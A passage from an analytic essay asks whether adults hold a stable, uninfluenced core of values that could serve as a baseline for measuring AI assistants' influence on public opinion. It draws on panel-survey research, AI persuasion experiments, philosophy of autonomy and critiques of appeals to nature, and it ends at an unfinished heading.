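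Hayek could answer that even De Beers had competitors. Ayer itself worried about "competitive luxuries", and couples in Germany and Italy kept getting engaged without diamonds. But Hayek's argument relies on those alternatives, and he doesn't establish how many or how strong they must be before customers are really choosing. The dependence effect doesn't answer that either, since wants come from outside people whether they learn them from one seller or a thousand.

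## Persuasion that fails: whether adults keep a stable core of values

De Beers could not make Germans or Italians want diamond rings, and China's new textbooks did not make students keener on protecting the environment. If most persuasion fails like this, adults may have a core of values that outside influence rarely changes. That core would be an attractive baseline, because the polling institute could look for the answers people keep returning to instead of having to imagine a decade without AI assistants.

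### Why most persuasion fails

People depend on what others tell them, and others sometimes lie. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber and six co-authors, argues that humans must therefore have ways of checking what they hear, since speakers would otherwise exploit listeners until listening no longer benefited them. The paper calls these mental checks *epistemic vigilance*. People use them to judge whether to believe a message, by considering whether the speaker is competent and honest and whether the message fits what they already think.

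One of the co-authors, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, applied the idea to propaganda and advertising in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and that mass persuasion works mainly when it tells them what they are already inclined to believe. The German evidence fits this, since the generation that went through Nazi schooling was most antisemitic where antisemitic parties had been popular before the First World War. But people who check new messages against their old beliefs protect those beliefs wherever they came from. Checking also gives little protection to a child who has no beliefs on the subject yet.

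Election research had led to a similar view decades earlier. For *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Few switched parties, and the campaign mostly strengthened existing intentions. In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper reviewed the existing research and concluded that the media usually reinforce the opinions people already hold. This line of research became known as the limited-effects tradition. It is weaker evidence for an uninfluenced core than it sounds, because something that keeps opinions in place also influences them. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues could also predict votes fairly well from people's income, religion and whether they lived in the country or in town, so the opinions that the campaign failed to change seem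 to have had social causes.

Field experiments give firmer numbers. A campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments from the United States and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and whose effects also averaged zero.

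Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects only in two rare situations. The first was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. By their summary of the research, a campaign in one state that used early experiments to choose whom to approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls and intuition. The second was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

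Choosing between two candidates is a special case, because most voters know which party they prefer and both sides are already campaigning. These experiments measure the effect of one more campaign contact, much like the estimates of how one more advertisement affects sales. They don't show how voters came to prefer a party.

### When a changed answer lasts

An average effect of zero can also hide people who moved in opposite directions. To find out whether individuals hold steady, researchers have to ask the same people the same question at least three times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used such surveys to compare two accounts of why answers change. Under *active updating*, a new experience changes a person's view, and later answers start from the changed view. Under *settled dispositions*, people return after temporary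 changes to attitudes they formed before adulthood.

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement on euthanasia at 40 out of 100, and two years later at 60. If she has updated her view, the best guess for her next answer is 60. If her disposition is settled, either answer could be the unusual one, so the best guess is the average, 50. Kiley and Vaisey's equation covers both possibilities:

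expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

The weight φ is close to 1 if people keep their changed answers and 0.5 if they return to a settled position. β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and α raises or lowers everyone's prediction by the same amount.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 items in the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had settled dispositions, about half (129) would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Only the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are evidence of lasting change, yet φ for this question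 was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the items.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 items. On most items, less than 1% of people made a lasting change, and it was never more than 5%. The clearest updating was in confidence in the government, confidence in banks and expectations of finding a good job, during years that included a change of president and a deep recession. All six questions on gay rights also showed updating, at a time when Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger people replacing older ones.

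Age clearly mattered for 22 items, and young people updated more on 14 of them. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, a question close to the institute's, the evidence of updating disappeared among people over 30. Older people updated more on the other eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to consider until middle age.

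A settled disposition need not be a firm conviction, since someone who answers almost at random also returns to the same average. Answers to some questions about race were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey hesitate to call them either settled or updating. Random errors in recording answers also push φ towards 0.5, so some real updating may have gone undetected.

The method cannot detect a change that everyone shares, and this limitation matters more for the running example. If an AI assistant permanently raised everybody's agreement by five points, α would absorb the increase and φ would stay at 0.5, so people would appear settled although all of them had changed.

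Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly dealt with this problem. They analysed each of the three groups of respondents separately, which turned the same 183 items into 536 sets of data, and looked for the model that best fitted all three answers, including the group's average. A settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71% of the sets and an updating model in 16%, while neither was clearly better in the rest. Among the items that all three groups answered, the settled-dispositions model fitted better in every group for 69 items, and the updating model fitted better in every group for only three. Those three were reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars, which are habits rather than opinions.

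They also tried a very strict model in which no individual changes permanently and the group's average never moves. It fitted 83% of the sets acceptably. So over four years, most American attitudes neither shifted on average nor changed permanently in many individuals. The 2021 results use the same questions and respondents, so they test the method but aren't new evidence. The interviews ended years before anyone had an AI assistant, so they can't show how adults respond to one.

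### Marriage, children and unemployment

Four years may be too short to catch the events that change adults. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running household surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. It found strong support for the view that people change permanently as they move through life, and that the changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. These lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year, which agrees with Kiley and Vaisey.

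Lasting change in a person's forties doesn't show that marriage or a new job caused it. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, points out that both theories predict little change in adults, so measuring the amount of change can't distinguish between them. He compared people who went through a transition, before and after it, with people who had not. The transitions were marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through divorce, separation or death, starting a first job, becoming unemployed and retiring.

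Using four of Lersch's surveys, from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, he found that none of these family events had a substantive effect on 40 measures of political belief. This general result held regardless of people's age at the time or their interest in politics. His measures included trust in other people and views on who should earn the family's income, but they left out much of what Lersch covered, so family events could still cause lasting changes in religion or in ideas about a good life.

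The disagreement has since narrowed. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a preprint by Kiley, Vaisey, Keskintürk and two colleagues, attributes the disagreement to studies that asked whether people change at all instead of how much. According to the abstract of a later version, researchers now broadly agree that people sometimes change a lot, but that the rate of lasting change in adulthood is low for most attitudes and practices.

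Deeper values may be less fixed than this suggests. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on psychological research in which people's personal values shifted predictably with age. This shift would be hard to see in Kiley and Vaisey's φ if everyone followed roughly the same path, because α would absorb it.

### Six points without a change of mind

Even if adults rarely change their values permanently, a society's values can still change through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with other views come of age. Suppose that 2% of adults are replaced each year, and that 40% of those leaving agree with the institute's statement, compared with 70% of those arriving. Agreement then rises by 2% of the 30-point difference, or 0.6 points, each year. Over ten years it goes from 50% to 56% without any adult changing their mind, which leaves only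 four of the institute's ten points to be explained by persuasion.

*Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey, 2023) attributes about 85% of the change in American attitudes to interracial marriage to cohort replacement. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against such marriages. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Vaisey concludes that most current cultural change comes from cohort replacement.

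The 85% depends on a statistical choice. Researchers want to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, but any two of these determine the third, so researchers can't tell from the data alone how to divide a change among the three.

There is also a limit to how fast cohort replacement can change opinion. At the worldwide rates that Strimling and colleagues measured, acceptance of homosexuality would rise from 50% to 65% in ten years. If 2% of the population is replaced each year, replacement alone could produce that rise only if the people entering the population were 75 points more accepting than those leaving it. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds, as Kiley and Vaisey's results for gay rights also indicate. This helps to reconcile Vaisey's view with Jansson and Strimling's argument that moral opinion has moved too fast for generations to explain, because replacement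 can account for slow changes but fast ones also need persuasion.

### Thirteen points in fourteen minutes

Campaign leaflets and short visits are a mild test of how stable adults' values are, because a voter can ignore them. An AI system can answer every objection for as long as the person keeps talking. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

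In the average condition, participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5.

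*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was more than skilled people could do by comparing AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The preprint covers 18,978 conversations in four experiments. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the typical policy conversation took 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and prepared in advance. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

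| Persuader | Change immediately afterwards |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers had them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

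Accuracy mattered much less, which weakens the case for epistemic vigilance. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In these conversations, people were poor at detecting falsehoods on subjects they knew little about.

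Adults were therefore easy to persuade, but most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the effect after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had been more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

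This is close to what settled dispositions would produce, and it matches the early campaign contact whose effect faded. The study doesn't show why people moved back. They may have thought of objections later, talked to friends who disagreed, or simply forgotten the arguments.

The remaining 1.9 points are still a problem for the view that the core is immune. They came from a single conversation, and people who use an assistant may talk with it every day. If each conversation left 1.9 points and these added up, five would leave almost ten. Nobody has tested whether they add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. However, the experiments may overstate what happens elsewhere, because the participants were paid to sit through a long political discussion that most people would avoid.

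All these experiments measured opinions on issues such as housing, taxation and immigration, not the abstract values behind them. Someone who cares about fairness can change their mind about a tax after hearing new figures and still care just as much about fairness. The 2025 results weakly suggest that much of the change was of this kind, because instructions to supply facts worked best, while instructions to reframe the issue around the listener's moral values worked worse than a plain request to be persuasive. But the researchers didn't measure deeper values before and after the conversations, so they can't rule out that some of those changed too. The institute's statement about euthanasia falls between an opinion and a value, because it concerns a single issue that many people connect closely with religion or their view of a good life.

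### What young adults bring with them

The evidence for a stable core is fairly good for people over 30, if "stable" means that most changes fade. We can learn little from it about where the core came from. Kiley and Vaisey found that attitudes to gender, family and race were mostly in place by age 18, the youngest age in the survey. Parents, friends and schools had years to influence people before then. If the stable adult core is a natural baseline, it consists largely of what other people taught the young a generation or more ago.

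A stable core of values also gives the institute two baselines. Of the older adults leaving the population, 40% agree with the statement, compared with 70% of the young adults entering it. Both groups may keep their answers for life, so the institute can't use stability to tell which figure is the natural one.

An AI system could also have its most lasting influence on the young. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only people aged 18 or over, so the experiments don't show how much an assistant changes a 14-year-old's opinions or how long the change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey note that few surveys follow adolescents' political development, and they call for more.

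Suppose that 55% of new adults, instead of 70%, would have agreed with the statement if they had grown up without assistants. Cohort replacement would then have raised agreement by three points over the decade, to 53%, instead of by six. The assistants account for the other three points, even though they never permanently changed any adult's mind. If their developer switched them off after ten years, those three points would not fade within months, as the effects on adults did. The 3% of adults who agree because they grew up with assistants would all be young, and they might keep that view for another fifty years.

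## Whether a person could have values that nobody influenced

Other people help to form even the views that adults keep for life. A polling institute looking for values free of all influence would therefore have to ask what people would value if nobody had ever taught them anything. Some anthropologists and philosophers think this question has no answer, because nobody would have values without other people.

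### Geertz on people without culture

In *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1966) argues against the view, which he traces to the Enlightenment, that human nature is the same everywhere and customs only cover it, like actors' costumes. If that were true, one could look behind the customs and see what people really want. Geertz replies that there is "no backstage" where people stop performing.

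Geertz argues from evolution that the human brain can't direct behaviour without culture. Some of the ape-men who appeared in Africa nearly four million years ago seem to have made simple tools and hunted, although their brains were no more than half the size of ours. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. So the brain grew for well over a million years while people were already relying on tools, cooperation and, later, language, and evolution favoured those who used them best. Earlier anthropologists had assumed that the human body finished evolving before culture began. Beavers build dams on instructions in their genes, but people need plans that others have taught them. Without culture, Geertz writes, people would be "unworkable monstrosities" with few useful instincts and hardly any recognisable feelings.

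Geertz had no people without culture to observe, so this is an inference. He calls his dates tentative, but his argument depends only on the long overlap between cultural and biological evolution. He may understate what is innate. Comparisons of identical and fraternal twins have since suggested that genes explain some of the differences between people's political opinions, and core disgust may be innate. But even someone born cautious or easily disgusted has to learn what euthanasia is before they can have an opinion about it, and they learn it from people who already have views about it.

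Geertz thinks the universals that all cultures share are nearly empty, which is a problem for anyone who looks there for uninfluenced values. Aztecs who cut out the hearts of living victims and Zuni who danced for rain both had "religion" only if the word means very little. Similarly, perhaps every society thinks that killing a person needs a justification, but that doesn't settle whether a painful illness is one.

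### Sandel and Taylor on the self

Geertz's claim concerns the human species, and in the 1980s the philosophers Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor made a related claim about each individual. Sandel's *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) criticises John Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their social position, abilities or idea of a good life. Sandel objects that this treats a person as existing before having any aims and then choosing some. He argues that people don't choose ties such as being a daughter or belonging to a community, and that these ties partly make up the person who does the choosing.

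Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989) gives language a similar role. To judge one of their own wishes as cowardly or generous, people need those words, and they learn them by talking with others. If Sandel and Taylor are right, the institute can't ask where a particular woman would stand if nobody had influenced her, because without those influences she would be someone else, or no one at all.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that people can question any of their attachments, even if not all at once. This is a good defence of the freedom to leave a church or a marriage. It doesn't show that a person could have uninfluenced values, because someone who questions one attachment still relies on the others.

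### The standards people use to judge influences

Instead of values that nobody influenced, one could look for values whose influences the person has checked and accepted. Suppose a woman comes to agree with the survey statement after an AI assistant shows her figures on the care of dying patients. She is glad she changed her mind, because she respects evidence. A chemistry teacher taught her to respect evidence, and she listened to him because her parents had taught her to respect teachers. She learned that from them at the age of three, when she had no standard by which to judge her parents.

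Her case is an example of a general argument, known as a regress because each step leads back to an earlier one:

1. Outside influences partly cause every view that a person holds on a question like this.
2. The view is the person's own only if they have examined those influences and accepted them.
3. To examine an influence, the person needs a standard, such as respect for evidence or for scripture.
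4. Outside influences partly caused that standard too, so the person must also have examined and accepted those.
5. Nobody can examine an endless series of standards, and a small child examines none.

Everyone's views therefore rest on some standard that they took from others without examining it, so by step 2 nobody's views are their own.

Two examples support step 4. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a want is a person's own if they wholeheartedly identify with it. Critics object that a hypnotist could implant the identification along with the want, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. The social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of someone addicted to willpower, whose wish to control their other wishes is itself a compulsion.

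The series could also end in an innate standard, which would not be an outside influence. But if Geertz is right, innate standards are too general to decide most moral questions.

The regress could also end in a standard that is correct, whoever taught it. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and is content with them. In her view, his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong, so he isn't free. By the same test, a person whose teachers gave them that ability would be free, however much the teachers had influenced them. This ends the regress, but it assumes that someone can recognise the correct moral standards, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need a natural baseline.

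### Impossible, or only an ideal?

The regress shows that no human being has uninfluenced values, but it leaves open whether such values are possible in principle. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. If the copy shared his values, nobody would have influenced it to hold them. Davidson denied that the copy would have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. If he is right, values need a history, and uninfluenced values are close to a contradiction. Otherwise they are possible but don't seem worth much, because the copy would agree with Davidson about everything and nobody would have more reason to respect its opinions than his.

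The baseline differs from idealisations in physics such as the frictionless plane, though a defender could compare the two. No one has ever built a frictionless plane, but physicists can polish a surface, watch a block slide further each time and work out the limit that the results approach. If the institute could take away a person's AI assistant, then their television, their school, and finally their family and language, their answer to the survey question might change at every step without settling, and at the end they would not understand the question. The philosopher Immanuel Kant described a similar mistake in a dove that feels the resistance of the air and imagines it would fly more easily in empty space, where there would be no air to hold it up.

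An idealisation that removes only one influence, such as Carroll and colleagues' AI that does nothing, avoids this problem, but the values it describes are still influenced by everything else.

One could also idealise in the opposite direction and give people every influence, as with Carroll and colleagues' omniscient user. *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (Elster, 1982) considers a mild version, in which children spend every second year in the countryside so that they can choose between rural and city life. Elster thinks they would be better informed when they chose but have "less substance as persons".

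### Why some influences are worse than others

Even if everyone's values are influenced, some influences may be better than others. Hayek's reply to Galbraith, that learned wants can be worth having, suggests this. The usual definition of personal autonomy, or self-government, also distinguishes between influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". This rules out only some outside forces, and three older cases help to show which.

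In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill disputed the belief, held by many of his contemporaries, that women were submissive by nature. He called this nature "an eminently artificial thing", the result of repressing some abilities and overdeveloping others. He compared it to a tree that men keep half in a vapour bath and half in the snow, while believing that it grew that way by itself. Men controlled nearly every privilege and ambition open to a woman, and they used her education to teach her that obedience was her duty.

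Mill also considered the kind of subtraction that the institute hopes to perform. To find a natural difference between the sexes, he argued, someone would have to deduct everything that education or circumstances could explain and count only what was left. He thought nobody knew enough about how circumstances form character to do this. In his view, asking women wouldn't settle the question yet either, because few could safely say what they thought, and their upbringing had shaped much of what they did say.

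Mill writes as if women had a real nature beneath the influence of society. Geertz would deny this, since everyone grows up in some culture. But Mill's objection doesn't depend on there being such a nature. He objects that the people who shaped women's character gained from the result and closed off alternatives that might have shown women other ways to live. His remedy is to let women try other lives and decide for themselves, which doesn't require anyone to know what their nature is.

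Elster describes a fox who can't reach some grapes and, without anyone controlling him, comes to believe they are sour. If the fox's wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do him no harm, even though he despises them only because he can't have them. Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. They arise "behind my back", without a decision, and Elster contrasts them with the Stoic or Buddhist practice of deliberately training oneself to want less. He allows that these preferences may suit rulers, whose subjects then ask for little, but he explains them by the subjects' own need to escape frustration.

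Elster says one sign of adaptive preferences is that they tend to reverse when circumstances do. Suppose agreement with the institute's statement rises from 50% to 60% after parliament legalises euthanasia. If parliament later repeals the law and agreement falls back to 50%, people were probably adjusting to what was available. If it stays at 60%, they may have learned something. He warns that a lasting change doesn't prove this, since addictions don't easily reverse either.

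Another sign of distorted preferences is a reversed ranking of the options. A free civilian would rather be free than be a concentration camp prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. If, once in the camp, he comes to think that being a guard is best of all, the camp has distorted his preferences. If he only stops caring whether he is free or in the camp, that could instead be the result of deliberate self-control.

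These signs can expose a bad process, but Elster admits that he can't define a good one. He can list many ways in which wants fail to be autonomous, but he can't conclude that a want that avoids them all is autonomous.

The third case is the deferential wife in Thomas Hill's 1973 essay *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991), which asks what could be wrong with servility if the only interests a person sacrifices are their own. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She isn't frustrated, and the example doesn't require anyone to be threatening her.

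Hill thinks her fault is a lack of self-respect. Hill later wrote in *Self-respect reconsidered* that such a person fails to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know about them or because they value them too little. This diagnosis doesn't mention where the attitude came from. A woman who had somehow arrived at it alone would have the same fault, so freedom from influence wouldn't have protected her.

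### Would she accept it if she knew?

The philosopher John Christman looks for a test of authentic desires that doesn't tell people what to value. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. In his 2009 version, the person reflects on the desire's history now, and the desire fails if they feel alienated from it, meaning that they judge it badly or react to it with a negative emotion. In both versions, the person must also be capable of competent reflection.

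Whether a person would still endorse a value after learning where it came from is a different question from whether the value is natural. A woman who got her kindness from her grandmother would probably be pleased to find that out, but a man who discovered that a company had invented the customer stories behind his opinion might well disown it. The raters in *Who's in Charge?* use a similar idea when they look for users who later reject a moral position that an AI talked them into.

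The institute could adapt Christman's test. Suppose 10% of adults have moved to agreement, nobody has moved away, and interviewers explain to each of the 10% how the change came about. If a third of them would rather not have been persuaded in that way, a little over three of the ten percentage points fail the test. The rest pass, although influence produced them too. The test applies equally to the original 50% who agreed all along. Interviewers could question them as well, and some might disown what a school or a church had taught them.

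The philosopher Paul Benson raises the main objection. He describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson thinks she would not have resisted that idea even if she had watched it take hold, because she would have judged it by the standards it was giving her. The same problem arises with the deferential wife, who may be grateful for her upbringing even if someone explains how it taught her to defer.

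One reply is to exclude only influences that damage a person's ability to reflect. But Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, says it is unclear whether the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine have lost that ability. If they haven't, then by this test their values are their own.

Some feminist philosophers accept that result. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know these practices limit their education and make them dependent on men, but they also value the standing the practices give them. Narayan doesn't want outsiders to treat them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". If any satisfied person might be a victim of their upbringing, an official could use that suspicion to overrule anyone.

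Benson's objection is strongest when the same process formed both a person's value and the standards they use to judge it. Most upbringings are more mixed. A woman may learn deference at home and fairness at school, and then use fairness to question deference. Someone who rejects a value they were raised to keep has probably found something wrong with it, while someone who accepts it may only be showing how well the teaching worked.

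### Influences that help people judge

Relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers developed, reject step 2 of the regress, which says that a person's values are their own only if the person has checked every influence. Annette Baier describes people as the heirs of others who formed and cared for them. Jennifer Nedelsky argues that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to be autonomous. On this view, people learn to judge for themselves much as they learn a language from their parents, which they can still use to disagree with them.

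Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. People can have these skills to different degrees, and the way a society raises girls can strengthen one skill and weaken another. Her examples include education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. These programmes influenced the women, but Meyers thinks they also made the women better able to decide for themselves.

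This reply must distinguish influences that build the ability to judge from those that replace one loyalty with another, and its supporters disagree about how. Marina Oshana requires real power over one's own life, so a slave isn't autonomous however clearly she thinks. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction may be acting autonomously if that conviction is what she cares about most, though less so than a woman who rejects such norms. Andrea Westlund asks whether the woman is willing to answer to other people for her commitment. The three could agree on everything that had influenced her and still disagree about whether her values were her own.

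## Whether a natural course of change would have any authority

Suppose the polling institute solved every measurement problem, and everyone accepted that agreement would have risen from 50% to 57% without AI assistants. A developer might then treat 57% as the public's real view and train its assistants to reflect it. But preferring 57% to 60% only because it is natural would be an appeal to nature.

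### Mill on following nature

Mill examined this inference in his essay *Nature*, published posthumously in 1874. He distinguished two meanings of the word. In the first, nature is everything that happens, including everything people do. A poisoner depends on the laws of chemistry as much as a doctor does. Telling people to follow nature in this sense is pointless because they can't do otherwise.

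In Mill's second sense of the word, nature is what happens without deliberate human action. Following nature in this sense would be irrational, because people act to change what would otherwise happen. Mill points out that digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes would all break a rule to follow nature. It would also be immoral, because nature burns, crushes and starves people every day, and courts would hang a person who did the same.

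On the first meaning of "natural", engineers and their products are part of nature, so 60% is as natural as 57%. On the second, the developer would have to follow whatever changes nobody intended. But a change isn't better because nobody intended it, since an unplanned famine can make people crueller and a teacher can set out to make them kinder.

A baseline still has some uses despite Mill's dilemma. Mill thought people should study nature closely in order to act well, but shouldn't imitate it. The institute could likewise use the 57% figure to learn what the assistants did without treating it as a target. Someone could also defend 57% as a target for a reason other than its being natural.

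### Sixty hours in a bakery

*Lochner's Legacy* (1987), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, examines a similar mistake by judges. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Critics usually complain that the judges overruled an elected legislature, but Sunstein thinks the deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as a neutral starting point. From that starting point, leaving bakers and employers to bargain looked like government inaction, while limiting hours looked like taking the bakers' side. But courts and legislatures had made the property and contract laws that gave each side its bargaining power.

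Judgments about a minimum wage depend on the starting point. Suppose a worker needs $14 a day to live, the employer pays $10 and public relief pays the other $4. Someone who starts from the market wage will say that a $14 minimum forces the employer to support the worker, while someone who starts from the living wage will say that the public is subsidising the employer when there is no minimum. The Supreme Court took roughly the first view in 1923 and the second in 1937.

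The institute's 50% is like the market wage. If a ministry taught one side of the question for decades, an assistant that leaves opinion alone looks neutral, and one that tells users what the lessons left out looks partisan. But if the baseline is opinion before the lessons, the second assistant is only undoing some of their effect. Sunstein's argument shows that any starting point needs a defence, but it doesn't show that the existing one is wrong. Judges may have good reasons to protect existing property, for example because people have planned their lives around it, and a developer may have similar reasons not to disturb existing values.

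### Would 54% be better?

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for things as they are, in the debate over whether to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising intelligence would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, they are implying that the present level is close to the best one, and they should explain why.

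The same test works on the survey item. We can ask someone who regrets that assistants raised agreement from 57% to 60% whether lowering it to 54% would have been better. If that would also have been worse, 57% must be about the best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because the process that produced it didn't aim at the right answer.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*. They imagine that a chemical in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people prevent this with a permanent treatment. When the chemical later disappears, intelligence will rise above its original level unless people undo the treatment. Most people wouldn't want to undo it, which suggests they never had a good reason to prefer the original level.

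Suppose a broadcaster's false stories about hospitals would cut agreement in the survey from 57% to 50%, but schools prevent this by teaching people to check medical claims. The broadcaster then closes, people keep the skill, and agreement rises to 60%. Hardly anyone would ask the schools to make people worse at checking claims to bring agreement back to 57%.

However, the test concerns levels, and people may object to how opinion moved. Someone could object to the assistants whichever direction they pushed, just as a voter can object to ballot-stuffing for either party without believing that the honest count picks the best candidate. But an honest count has authority because voters took part under rules that applied to everyone. Opinion would have reached 57% without such rules, under the influence of advertisers, ministries and anyone else who could reach the public. The critic therefore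 has to identify what the assistants did wrong, such as deceiving people, and object to the advertisers and ministries that did the same.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify keeping things as they are, because a trait may be well adapted to its surroundings or a change may carry risks. Both reasons have serious defenders when applied to a society's values.

### Traditions that outlasted their rivals

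In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argued that inherited rules deserve respect because of how they survived. Knowledge about how to live together is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it. Groups follow different rules about property, honesty and contracts, often without knowing what the rules achieve. Groups with better rules prosper and grow, and others join or imitate them. He concluded that the rules that last reflect more experience than any one person could have.

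Henrich makes a similar case from anthropology in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). *Tradition Is Smarter Than You Are*, an essay on his argument, recounts his example of European explorers who died in deserts, jungles and the Arctic, where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of generations. Another example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon grate it, wash it and leave it for days before baking it. Boiling it would remove the bitter taste and most immediate symptoms, but the remaining cyanide can cause illness years later, so a clever cook who dropped the extra steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong at first.

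This is a good reason to be slow to discard an old practice, but it gives little support to the institute's 57% figure. The seven points that supposedly came naturally are ten years old, too recent to have been tested over a long period. Taken strictly, the argument favours whatever view people held for centuries, which may correspond to a figure far below 50%. It also gives no preference to unplanned change, since the marriage rules that medieval bishops wrote deliberately lasted for centuries too.

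Hayek didn't regard these traditions as natural either. He placed them "between instinct and reason" and thought they had taught people to restrain instincts suited to life in small bands. He also denied that survival makes a tradition good, any more than it makes cockroaches good. Chinese families, for example, bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years.

### Keeping to a familiar course

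The other defence is caution. People know roughly what happens when parents, priests, newspapers and advertisers shape a society's values, because they have seen it many times. They have no comparable experience of a few AI systems talking to everyone. Even if the familiar course is mediocre, keeping close to it may avoid the worst outcomes. This is probably the best reason to care about a baseline.

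Caution, though, supports a range rather than a single figure. If assistants moved the institute's item by 40 points in ten years, a cautious developer should be alarmed. But a move from 50% to 60% is smaller than the average rise in acceptance of homosexuality over a decade, so caution gives hardly any reason to prefer 57% to 60%. The familiar course of cultural change also included Nazi schooling, and staying on that course is safe only if it isn't getting worse.

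### Hanson's argument that the filter has failed

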